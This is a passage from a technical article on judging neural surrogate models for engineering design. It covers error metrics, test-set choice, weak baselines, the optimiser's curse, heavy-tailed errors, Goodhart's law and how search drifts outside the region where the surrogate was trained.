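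A relative error also depends heavily on the quantity the absolute error is divided by. In *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates*, Shukla, Redding and colleagues (2026) combined a DeepONet, a kind of neural operator, with a Transolver to predict the flow around blunt-nosed vehicles at 11 times the speed of sound. The error was 0.019 per cent for the amount of nitrogen and 10.6 per cent for nitric oxide. Most of the air is nitrogen, while nitric oxide is almost absent from most of the flow, so the same absolute error gives a much larger percentage for nitric oxide.

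R² compares the squared error with the variation in the true values, whose average is q̄:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (q̂ᵢ − qᵢ)² / Σᵢ (qᵢ − q̄)².

Some papers use R² to mean the squared correlation between predictions and true values. This measure does not capture consistent errors, so a surrogate that doubled every drag value would score a perfect 1. For X-MeshGraphNet's lift predictions, the squared correlation was 0.961 but R² as defined here was 0.898, because the model consistently underestimated the strongest downforce.

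All of these measures give little weight to a small region, even if it is important. The steel-plate model by Kunz and Choudhary was accurate overall on the plate with a hexagonal hole, but its largest errors were at the edge of the hole, where the stress is highest. An engineer checking whether the plate will fail most needs accurate predictions there.

With a surrogate that predicts one time step at a time, the engineer also has to choose when to measure the error. The rollouts of MeshGraphNets and GNS showed that the error after one step is a poor guide to accuracy at the end of a long simulation. In a chaotic flow, however, the error at the end of a rollout can be too strict a test. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in their review of the evidence for learned solvers, *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, that for such flows it matters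 more whether the rollout keeps the right long-run behaviour.

### From pressure to drag

To compute the force on a wing, a program adds up the contributions of many small patches of its surface:

F = Σᵢ (pᵢnᵢ + τᵢ)Aᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the pressure on a patch, Aᵢ is its area, nᵢ is the direction in which the air presses on it, and τᵢ is the friction along it. Drag is the part of F that points downstream. In the sum, the forward push from pressure on the rear of a body cancels much of the backward push from pressure on the front.

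Two surrogates with the same 2 per cent relative error in the pressure field can have very different errors in drag. Suppose the air pushes backwards on the front of a body with a force of 100 and forwards on its rear with a force of 90, so the pressure drag is 10. A surrogate that overestimates every pressure by 2 per cent also overestimates the drag by 2 per cent. A surrogate that overestimates the pressure on the front by 2 per cent and underestimates it on the rear by 2 per cent gives forces of 102 and 88.2, and therefore a drag of 13.8, which is 38 per cent too high.

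The location of an error matters as well as its sign. *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (Yang, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a transformer trained on aircraft wings. One learned only to match the flow at the surface, and the other was also penalized for errors in the total forces. The first was more accurate on surface flow but less accurate on lift and drag. Its pressure errors were larger near the root of the wing, where the wing is widest from front to back and an error has more effect on lift. For drag, its errors were smaller but biased in one direction, while the second version's errors largely cancelled.

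Shukla and colleagues give further reasons why a surrogate with a good field score may still be inaccurate on the quantities that designers use. In one of their meshes, only about one cell in 190 lies on the vehicle's surface, so an average over the whole volume gives almost no weight to the region that determines drag and heating. Heating also depends on how steeply the temperature changes next to the wall, and small errors in a field can produce large errors in its gradient. For one test shape, the error was 3.2 per cent in density and 18.7 per cent in the density gradient. Much of that error came from a shock wave that the surrogate had placed very slightly out of position.

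Adding up a field can also reduce the error. On one vehicle shape, the surface pressure was off by 2.85 per cent and the drag by only 1.24 per cent, because overestimates and underestimates along the surface mostly cancelled. The only way to find out is to measure the error in the derived quantity itself, as Shukla and colleagues did for all 37 of their vehicle shapes:

| Quantity | Mean error | Largest error | R² |
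|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | 1.16% | 3.01% | 0.96 |
| Average heating of the wall | 1.62% | 3.35% | 0.91 |
| Peak heating of the wall | 5.29% | 8.05% | 0.26 |

Peak heating is the value at a single point, so errors at different points cannot cancel as they can in an average. The average error of 5.29 per cent may be acceptable for estimating peak heating on one vehicle, but peak heating varies little between these shapes, and the surrogate captures only about a quarter of that variation. It overestimated peak heating for all 37 shapes. A constant overestimate would not affect the ranking, but the error left after correcting for it is comparable to the differences between shapes. The researchers therefore base their quantitative conclusions on drag and average heating, and recommend checking any ranking by peak heating in the simulator.

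### Rankings and error bars

When the surrogate's job is to choose between designs, rank correlation looks like a more direct measure. Spearman's version compares each design's true rank with its predicted rank. If dᵢ is the difference for design i and there are n designs, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σᵢdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for a perfect ranking, but it depends on the whole list, not just the top. Suppose a surrogate ranks 100 wings correctly except that it reverses the order of the ten best. The sum of the squared rank differences is 330, so ρ is 0.998, even though the surrogate's first choice is really the tenth-best wing. A high R² also does not guarantee low regret, which is the true value lost by taking the surrogate's choice.

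Some surrogates, such as Gaussian processes, also give an uncertainty for each prediction. Calibration measures whether those uncertainties are the right size. If a surrogate gives a 95 per cent range for the drag of each wing, about 95 per cent of the true values should fall inside their ranges, which an engineer can check by counting. Wider ranges contain more of the true values, so the engineer should also report the average width. A surrogate that gave every wing the same very wide range could be well calibrated and still not help an engineer decide which predictions to trust.

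Calibration is also an average over the test set. If 95% ranges contain the drag of 950 out of 1,000 test wings, their coverage is exactly right. But the 50 misses could all be among the wings with the lowest predicted drag, which are the ones an engineer would want to build. Checking coverage separately for those wings would reveal the problem, but it requires a larger test set to include enough of them.

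### Choosing the test set

Researchers usually test a surrogate on a random share of the simulator runs, held out from training. This can make the test far too easy when several runs are nearly alike. The racing-wing dataset has 770 simulations but only 194 different wings, because most wings appear at four heights above the ground. If a random 80 per cent of the simulations were used for training, about 99 per cent of the test simulations would be of a wing that was also in the training set at another height. Cenzato and colleagues therefore keep all the simulations of a wing together, in either the training set or the test set. They also provide a test on 20 wings whose cross-sections do not appear in training, and another split that puts many of the wings with the highest and lowest drag in the test set.

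Kunz and Choudhary tested their steel-plate graph network on its 11 training plates under three new loads. For nine of the plates, R² was above 0.97 at every load. The plate with no hole and the plate with a one-inch hole did worse, and the latter scored only 0.58 at the lightest load. R² varied far more widely on new hole shapes than in this test. A random split of the 220 training simulations would have been an even easier test than the new loads, because for almost every test run, the training set would have included the same plate at both a higher and a lower load. The score would probably have been close to 1, with no sign that the model fails on the large J.

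Simulator runs are often too scarce to set many aside for testing. Shukla and colleagues therefore left out one vehicle shape at a time, trained the surrogate on the others, and tested it on the missing shape, repeating this until every shape had served as the test. Their 37 shapes came in two separately simulated families, so each surrogate trained on only 19 or 16 shapes.

A single number sets the curvature of each vehicle's body, which puts the shapes of a family in order. For 33 of the tests, there were training shapes on both sides of the missing one. The other four tests left out a shape at the end of a family, so the surrogate had to predict beyond its training range. The researchers also compared two ways of predicting how the flow changes with the shape: a small neural network and a standard curve drawn through the training cases. These are the errors in pressure:

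| Test shapes | Method | Mean | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 inside the range | Neural network | 3.3% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| | Curve | 2.8% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 4 beyond the range | Neural network | 6.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| | Curve | 106.3% | 23.5% | 375.2% |
| All 37 | Neural network | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| | Curve | 14.0% | 2.8% | 375.2% |

Over all 37 shapes, the curve has the lower median error and the neural network has the lower mean error, so a paper that reported only one measure could make either method look better. The curve is slightly more accurate inside the training range, but its prediction for one shape outside that range is useless and accounts for 88 per cent of the total error in the four outer tests. The researchers prefer the neural network for design work because a search often proposes shapes outside the training range, where one very inaccurate prediction could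 mislead it.

The neural network's 9 per cent is the largest error in 37 tests, only four of which went beyond the training range. The tests are also fairly easy because only one number varies, so most shapes left out of training have a close neighbour on each side. A new design for a part with 16 design parameters, like the U-channel in the crash study by Li and colleagues, can differ from all the training designs in far more ways.

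### Weak baselines

A surrogate has to be faster than the simulator as well as accurate, because the simulator is more accurate by definition. Papers often measure this speed advantage by comparing the surrogate with a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on equations related to fluid flow. They judged that 60 of them (79 per cent) used a weak baseline, meaning a comparison that makes the standard solver look worse than it is.

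Two faults can make a surrogate's speed-up look larger than it is. The first is comparing the surrogate and a standard solver at different accuracies. Any standard solver can run faster on a coarser mesh if the user accepts a larger error. Suppose a simulator takes 100 seconds to produce nearly exact training data, and a surrogate takes one second with an error of 3 per cent. The surrogate appears to be 100 times faster, but if the simulator could reach the same error in two seconds on a coarse mesh, the fair speed-up is a factor of two. The second fault is comparing the surrogate with a solver that is much slower than the best one for the problem.

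MeshGraphNets is among the 60 because of the first fault. Its CPU speed-ups were measured fairly, with the surrogate and the simulators on the same hardware, but the simulators ran at the accuracy needed to produce the training data. A coarser simulation might have matched the surrogate's accuracy in less time.

McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the published comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. The most cited of the 76 papers had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to seven times. In another paper, a method described as 12 times faster was actually 35 to 500 times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, which have very efficient solvers, so the results may not carry over to a full aircraft. The review also left out simulators that average over turbulence, the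 kind used for the racing-wing data and much of industrial aerodynamics.

Selective reporting makes the published record look even better. In a random sample of papers on solving such equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which learn from the equations themselves and which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers at this task. Only five of the 60 abstracts compared the networks' speed with a standard solver's, while 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage mentioned it in the abstract. Researchers who value these networks for other purposes may have had little reason to discuss speed. Still, the gap is large, as one would expect if people tend to leave out unfavourable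 comparisons.

Later work has made some of the comparisons the review asked for. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared neural operators with solvers suited to each of three problems: flow through porous rock, a turbulent two-dimensional flow, and the pressure on a vehicle. On all three, the neural operators were faster at low to moderate accuracy, sometimes by a wide margin, but the standard solvers did better at high accuracy. Adding training data had diminishing returns. For the porous-rock problem, going from 1,000 to 8,000 training examples only lowered the error from 0.92 to 0.49 per cent. These results leave out the computation needed to create the data and train the model, which favours the surrogates.

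Huang and colleagues did include that computation. On a similar porous-rock problem, they found that a surrogate with an error below 1 per cent had to be used for more than 30,000 queries before it saved any computation. In one published application, a surrogate that was 440 times faster per query made the whole job only about 1.5 times faster. They also reran a different method with its original code and, on every non-trivial case, got errors 1.8 to 40 times larger than those originally reported. But their version of another well-known surrogate did better than its published result.

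Comparisons between surrogates can have weak baselines too. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) reports that one neural operator, after light tuning, beat both published operator baselines on 15 of 17 tasks within the same computing budget. Rankings also depend on the benchmark. In published results that Huang and colleagues collected, the Fourier neural operator beat a rival network on every task in one benchmark suite but on only 20 per cent of the tasks in another. X-MeshGraphNet's last place on the racing wing is therefore weak evidence against graph networks in general, especially since that comparison used each model's default learning rate and training length.

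### The simulator and the real wing

Let y be the drag of a real wing. The surrogate's total error splits into two parts:

f̂(x) − y = (f̂(x) − f(x)) + (f(x) − y).

A test on held-out simulator runs measures only the surrogate's error relative to the simulator. It does not measure the simulator's error relative to the real system, which includes numerical error and the effects of whatever the simulator's equations leave out.

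The second part can be as large as the first. Cenzato and colleagues checked their simulator by running it on a mesh with almost three times as many cells, and both lift and drag changed by less than 1 per cent. That is a good result for a simulator, but AB-UPT's average error is also just under 1 per cent, so a surrogate that matched these simulations even more closely might not get any closer to the real wing. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) suggests a similar limit on another benchmark, where five methods score within two-thirds of a percentage point of each other. It attributes the plateau to the quality of the simulated data, though it did not rerun the simulations to check. Drag may be especially prone to this problem, since it took much more mesh refinement to settle than lift did in the airfoil simulations of *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural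 surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026).

The hypersonic study has larger gaps of the second kind. Its 37 shapes imitate a vehicle's nose worn away by extreme heat, but the simulations include no melting or burning. They also treat the flow as two-dimensional, which lowers the heating at the tip compared with a round nose. Shukla and colleagues warn against applying the absolute values to a real vehicle and expect the differences between shapes to be more dependable. They also modelled a three-dimensional vehicle that other researchers had tested in a wind tunnel, but did not compare their results with the measurements. Rerunning a chosen design in the simulator can reveal errors in the surrogate, but finding errors in the simulator requires a physical test.

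### What a held-out score supports

If an engineer draws test wings at random from the same distribution as the training wings, the average error on them is a fair estimate of the average error on other wings drawn the same way. If the errors have a standard deviation of s, an average over n independent wings is typically off by about s/√n. Similar simulations add little to n. The main racing-wing test has 71 simulations but only 18 wings, so the precision of its averages is closer to that of 18 independent simulations than 71.

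A low average error on test wings is evidence that the surrogate is accurate on average for similar wings, but the average can include rare large errors. Suppose a surrogate is off by 0.5 per cent on 99 per cent of wings and by 50 per cent on the rest. Its average error is about 1 per cent, and a test on 18 random wings would include none of the bad cases about 83 per cent of the time. An optimiser selects wings by their predicted drag, so if the bad predictions are too low, a search for the lowest drag will tend to choose those wings.

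## Why picking the best prediction picks overestimates

A surrogate can overstate the value of its top-ranked design even if every candidate resembles the training data and the errors average out to zero. Picking the highest prediction is enough to cause this. A wing can rank first because it is good or because the surrogate overestimates it, and usually both contribute.

### A list of 1,000 wings

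Suppose an engineer has a fixed list of 1,000 wings from the same distribution as the training wings. The objective this time is something to maximise, such as the ratio of lift to drag. If the engineer measures it in standard deviations from the average wing, the true values f(x) have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they also follow a normal distribution. The surrogate predicts

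f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x),

where the errors e(x) are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, independent of each other and of the true values. This surrogate is unbiased, because for wings of any given quality the overestimates and underestimates cancel. Its R² is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the predictions have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top prediction therefore averages 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.62.

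To find the true value of that wing, take all the wings that have the same prediction. Their average true value is the prediction multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from real differences between wings:

E[f | f̂] = (1/1.25) × f̂ = 0.8 f̂.

The top wing's true value therefore averages 0.8 × 3.62 = 2.90, and its error averages the remaining 0.72. A prediction of 3.62 could come from a wing with a true value of 3.62 and no error, or from one with a true value of 2.90 and an error of 0.72. The second is nearly four times as likely because wings at 2.90 are much more common than wings at 3.62. Errors are therefore positive on average among wings with the same high prediction, even though they average zero among wings with the same true value.

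The top prediction would be too high in about 94 per cent of such lists. Calibration doesn't help, because a range of 0.98 either side of each prediction contains the true value for 95 per cent of all wings but only about 71 per cent of the top-ranked ones.

Choosing the top prediction is still a good decision. A wing picked at random has an average value of 0, and the best wing on the list averages 3.24, so the average regret is only 0.34. No other rule based on these predictions alone would do better on average. Longer lists give better wings and also larger overestimates:

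| Wings on the list | Top prediction | True value of that wing | Overestimate | Best wing on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 0.86 | 3.85 |

Even a fairly poor surrogate can be useful for choosing from a fixed list. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.44 between predicted and measured efficiency on held-out solar cell recipes. The ten recipes with the highest predictions still averaged a measured efficiency of 23.7 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for a random choice. According to the paper, this result does not extend to recipes that an optimiser generates.

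### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the client should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero, and independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With ten options it is 1.54. Equal options are the worst case, because their estimates differ only through error. When the true values differ, the best option often has the highest estimate because it is better, and the expected disappointment falls. Smith and Winkler's original figures exaggerated how quickly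 it falls as the true values move apart, because of a mistake in their simulation. According to their correction (2007), three options with true values spaced one standard deviation apart give an expected disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed, even though the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

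Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof of the general result. Let a be the candidate with the highest prediction and b the candidate that is truly best. Then

f̂(a) − f(a) ≥ f̂(a) − f(b) ≥ f̂(b) − f(b).

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the second because a has the higher prediction. The identity of b doesn't depend on the errors, so if the predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The overestimate on the left therefore averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be normally distributed or independent.

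Correlation between the errors changes the size of the effect. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst picks it. If both errors always go the same way, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the average disappointment is zero. A surrogate usually makes similar errors on similar shapes, so 1,000 small variations on one wing behave like a much shorter list of independent candidates.

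*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that an analyst may well have chosen the best option and still have overestimated its value. The same error occurs in auctions, where people call it the winner's curse. The contractor who wins with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost of the job.

The inflated estimate can matter to an engineer as much as the choice of design, because the engineer may use it to decide whether a new wing is worth building or when to stop searching. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that 53 of 55 papers from one leading management journal estimated the benefit of a policy from a model fitted to data, a method prone to this bias. They also show that large false benefits can appear even with an accurate model, good calibration and held-out data, which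 researchers cite to defend the method.

Overestimation can be worse in searches that accept one change at a time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out the case of a single harmful proposal. Suppose a change to a wing lowers its value by 1, the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the optimiser keeps the change only if the surrogate predicts an improvement. The optimiser then keeps the change about 16 per cent of the time. The average error in those cases is 1.53, so the surrogate predicts an average gain of 0.53 from a change that actually loses 1. If most proposals are harmful, as they may be once a design is already good, many of the accepted changes can be harmful too.

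The same effect can occur with constraints. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents search for better wing designs, points out that a search favours designs whose constraint violations the surrogate misses. For example, a wing that is too thin has less drag than one that is thick enough, so the search favours it if the surrogate wrongly predicts that it is thick enough.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates before comparing them, using Bayes' rule to combine each one with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. For the 1,000 wings, this means multiplying every prediction by 0.8. The top prediction then becomes 2.90, which is correct on average. The ranking stays the same because all the predictions shrink by the same proportion, so the regret is still 0.34. If the surrogate were less reliable for some wings, their predictions would shrink more, and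 a different wing might come first.

Gaussian processes already do something like this, since their predictions return to a typical value far from any simulator run. But as Ben-Haim notes, it is hard to know which probability distributions to use. The factor of 0.8 came from knowing exactly how much the wings and the errors vary, but an engineer has to estimate both.

### Accuracy, ranking and regret

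A more accurate surrogate would reduce the overestimate in the worked example, to about 0.03 if the error were 0.1 instead of 0.5. But Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that even a surrogate with an R² close to 1 can lead to the worst possible choice. Their counterexamples are simple enough to check by hand.

A surrogate with a high R² can still lead an engineer to the worst possible choice. For example, half of 1,000 candidates might have a true value of 1 and the other half a true value of 0. If the surrogate is exactly right about 999 of them but predicts 1.1 for a candidate whose true value is 0, its R² is 0.995. An engineer who picks the candidate with the highest prediction then gets 0 instead of 1. A surrogate with a low R² can also lead to the best choice. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3, R² is −7,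 but the engineer still picks the better candidate.

Two surrogates with the same mean squared error can also lead to opposite results. Suppose one of 100 wings has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. Surrogate A is wrong by 0.2 on every wing. It predicts at least 0.8 for the good wing and at most 0.2 for the rest, so the engineer picks the good one. Surrogate B is exactly right on 99 wings but predicts 2 for a wing with a value of 0, so the engineer picks that one. Both surrogates have a mean squared error of 0.04, which doesn't show that B's largest overestimate is much bigger than A's.

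These counterexamples rely on one badly placed error, which real surrogates may or may not have. Ma and Zhao also bound the overestimate for better-behaved errors. If the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate of the top choice from N candidates is at most

2σ√(ln N).

For the 1,000 wings the bound is 2.63, far above the actual overestimate of 0.72. The bound has to cover lists on which all the candidates are equally good, so that only the errors determine their order. With σ = 0.5, the overestimate on such a list would be 1.62. Ma and Zhao prove that on these lists the overestimate grows in proportion to √(ln N), so no bound with slower growth is possible. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the bound by only 41 per cent.

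The overestimate and the regret are different quantities, and a standard identity that Ma and Zhao use connects them. With a as the chosen candidate and b as the best one,

f(b) − f(a) = [f(b) − f̂(b)] + [f̂(b) − f̂(a)] + [f̂(a) − f(a)].

The first bracket is the underestimate of the best candidate, the second is the gap between the two predictions, and the third is the overestimate of the chosen candidate. The second is never positive. For the 1,000 wings, the brackets average 0, −0.38 and 0.72, which add up to the regret of 0.34. The surrogate therefore needs to be accurate on only these two designs to avoid regret, but nobody can identify them in advance.

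Ma and Zhao then prove that the regret is at most ε on every possible list if and only if the surrogate never ranks two candidates in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than ε. If the surrogate does misrank such a pair, its regret on a list of just those two candidates is above ε. If it never does, the chosen candidate can't be more than ε below the best one, because otherwise the best one would have had the higher prediction.

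This condition concerns only order, but it is very strict because it covers every possible list. The surrogate in the worked example fails it badly, reversing about 8 per cent of the pairs that differ by a full standard deviation. Its average regret on a random list of 1,000 is still only 0.34, because most of those reversals occur well below the top of the list.

### 432 surrogates with known answers

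R² can provably fail. To measure how often it does, Ma and Zhao used three problems for which they knew the true value of every candidate. Each candidate was a way of setting up a machine-learning model, and a full training run took the place of the simulator. The first problem had 1,152 settings for gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. The second had 576 settings for a support-vector machine, a kind of classifier. The third used NAS-Bench-201, a public table of 15,625 small neural networks with their measured accuracies.

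For each problem, Ma and Zhao trained surrogates from six families, none of them graph neural networks: random forests, a more randomised variant of random forests, gradient boosting, a deliberately cautious version of gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and ridge regression (a linear model). They trained each family on three sizes of training set, from 40 to 400 examples, with four random seeds per size, which makes 72 surrogates. They did this once with training examples from the whole range of candidates and once with examples only from the worse half, for a total of 432 surrogates across all the problems.

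They then used each surrogate to choose the candidate with the best prediction from each of thousands of random lists of 100, and recorded the average regret. The table shows how well two measures ranked the 72 surrogates in each condition. A figure of 1 would mean that a surrogate with a better score always had lower regret.

| Candidates | Training examples | R² | Rate of reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
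| Gradient boosting settings | Whole range | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| | Worse half | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Support-vector settings | Whole range | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| | Worse half | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Neural networks | Whole range | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| | Worse half | 0.33 | 0.56 |

R² was a fair guide on the first problem but a poor one on the third. Extrapolation by the surrogates trained on the worse half doesn't explain the difference, because R² did almost as badly on the neural networks when the training examples covered the whole range. The two lowest figures are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.13 to 0.59 and 0.08 to 0.54. Counting reversals among clearly separated pairs worked better in all six conditions, as the condition on order would suggest. A measure based on checking the surrogates' top choices did better still, at 0.89 to 0.99.

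Two ridge regressions that Ma and Zhao trained in the same way on the second problem overpredicted similar shares of random candidates by more than a set tolerance, 24.7 and 25.2 per cent. But when each was used to pick the candidate with the best prediction from lists of 1,000, the first overpredicted its pick in none of the trials and the second in all of them.

The way Ma and Zhao drew those lists helps explain the contrast. They sampled at random from only 576 settings, with repeats, so any one setting appeared on about 82 per cent of the lists. Each surrogate must have picked the same few settings repeatedly, and the result depended on whether it overpredicted those few. An engineer with one surrogate and one list faces the same risk, which an error rate measured on random candidates does not reveal.

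Ridge regression was similarly erratic on the first problem. Each of ten fits overpredicted between 28 and 33 per cent of random candidates. On lists of 1,000, four fits picked an overpredicted candidate almost every time, five almost never did, and one did 13 per cent of the time. Random forests and nearest neighbours overpredicted up to a third of random candidates, yet their choices from long lists were almost never overpredicted. This is probably because these methods predict by averaging training results. Unlike a linear model's predictions, theirs can't exceed the best training result, and they tend to be too low for the best candidates, much like predictions after a Bayesian adjustment.

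### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. In the worked example, an error above 2.5 would occur about once in 3.5 million wings. If the surrogate were instead exactly right on 99 per cent of wings and wrong by 5 on the rest, half too high and half too low, the errors would still average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and R² would still be 0.75.

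A list of 1,000 wings now contains about five whose predictions are 5 too high, and one of these nearly always ranks first. The true value of the top-ranked wing averages about 1.1, compared with 2.90 when the errors were normal. A list of 100 wings often contains no such error, and the true value of its top-ranked wing averages about 1.6. With this surrogate, searching ten times as many wings leads to a worse choice on average, which is overoptimisation on a fixed list.

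The harm is limited in this example because no error is larger than 5. On a much longer list, many wings would have an error of 5, and the best of them would be good wings. Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows, so longer lists keep producing much larger errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors by selecting candidates with predictions above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit, assuming that the errors are independent of the true values. If the tail of the errors shrinks faster than any exponential, as with normal errors, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates also rises without limit. With normal errors, a very high prediction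 usually comes from a very good wing combined with a fairly large error. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, a very high prediction usually comes from one enormous error on an ordinary wing, and the average true value falls back to that of a candidate picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates first rises, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to the average for all candidates. They derive a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between predictions and true values, an engineer should keep at least the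 top 14 per cent of candidates, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the worked example, the engineer kept one wing in 1,000 with a correlation of only 0.89, and this did no harm because the errors were normally distributed.

The outcome depends on how the tail of the errors compares with the tail of the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that if the true values have the heavier tail, the highest predictions are an excellent guide, because a truly exceptional candidate is then more likely than an exceptional error. If the errors depend on the true values, however, selecting the highest predictions can be harmful. In one of their constructions, the errors average zero at every level of quality but have the heaviest tails for the worst candidates, and stricter selection makes the outcome worse without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that errors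 and true values are probably not independent in practice, so neither their reassuring result nor their alarming one applies directly to a real surrogate.

*Materials property prediction using symmetry-labeled graphs as atomic-position independent descriptors* (2019) tested a surrogate that represents materials as graphs. Its root-mean-square error was considerably higher than its average absolute error, a sign that the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Faulty database entries may have caused some of the outliers. Tails can also be heavier than those of a normal distribution without meeting the definition of heavy-tailed that Kwa and colleagues use. The two language-model reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

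### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The selection effect on a fixed list is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. They model it as in the worked example, with a true value plus normal noise, and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Selecting for a high prediction also selects for a high error. The same mechanism applies when errors are heavy-tailed, but the consequences are much worse.

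In the causal form, someone acts on a measure and breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speeds to place windmills, which then slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests a version for language models. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. The adversarial form requires another party with different goals, such as a contractor who is paid according to the surrogate's score and adjusts a design to improve it. A numerical optimiser has no goals of its own, so this form matters less in wing design.

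The extremal form occurs when selection leads to candidates unlike any the measure was tested on. A polynomial that fits well over the observed range may omit terms that matter beyond it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Bayesian shrinkage can in principle correct the regressional form, since the errors on a fixed list resemble those on the test set. The meaningless airfoils from the NeuralFoil search are an extremal case, and tests on ordinary airfoils would not have measured the errors on them.

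## How search leaves the region where the surrogate is accurate

An optimiser that creates its own designs, instead of choosing from a fixed list, can reach regions of the design space where the surrogate has no training data. The surrogate's errors there can be very large, even if it fits its training data well.

Suppose a wing has one design variable, x, and the engineer wants to maximise a true objective of f(x) = 2x − x². The simulator runs are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The straight line that best fits them is

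f̂(x) = x + 1/6.

The surrogate is a straight line with an R² of 0.94, and between x = 0 and x = 1 it is never off by more than 0.17. The optimiser may search from x = 0 to x = 3. The line rises over that whole range, so the optimiser picks x = 3, where the surrogate predicts 3.17 but the true value is −3. The best design is x = 1, where the true value is 1.

The remedies for a fixed list of candidates don't work here. More simulator runs between 0 and 1 would not change the fitted line, and a held-out test on that range would again give an R² of 0.94. Shrinking every prediction by the same proportion would still rank x = 3 first. A quadratic surrogate would fit perfectly, but only because the true function in this example is quadratic.

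### Following the surrogate's gradient

The gradient of f̂ is the list of its slopes, one for each design variable. Software can compute it for a neural network in little more time than a prediction takes, so many searches simply follow it uphill. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, write the standard update as

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + η∇f̂(x(t))].

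The search usually starts from one of the better designs in the training data. At each step, the program computes the gradient ∇f̂ at the current design and moves the design along it by an amount that depends on the step size η. If the new design breaks a limit, Π moves it to the nearest allowed one. The program takes a set number of steps without running the simulator.

The straight line has a slope of 1 everywhere. With a start at x = 0.5 and a step size of 0.25, the search goes like this:

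| Step | x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.17 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.17 | −3.00 |

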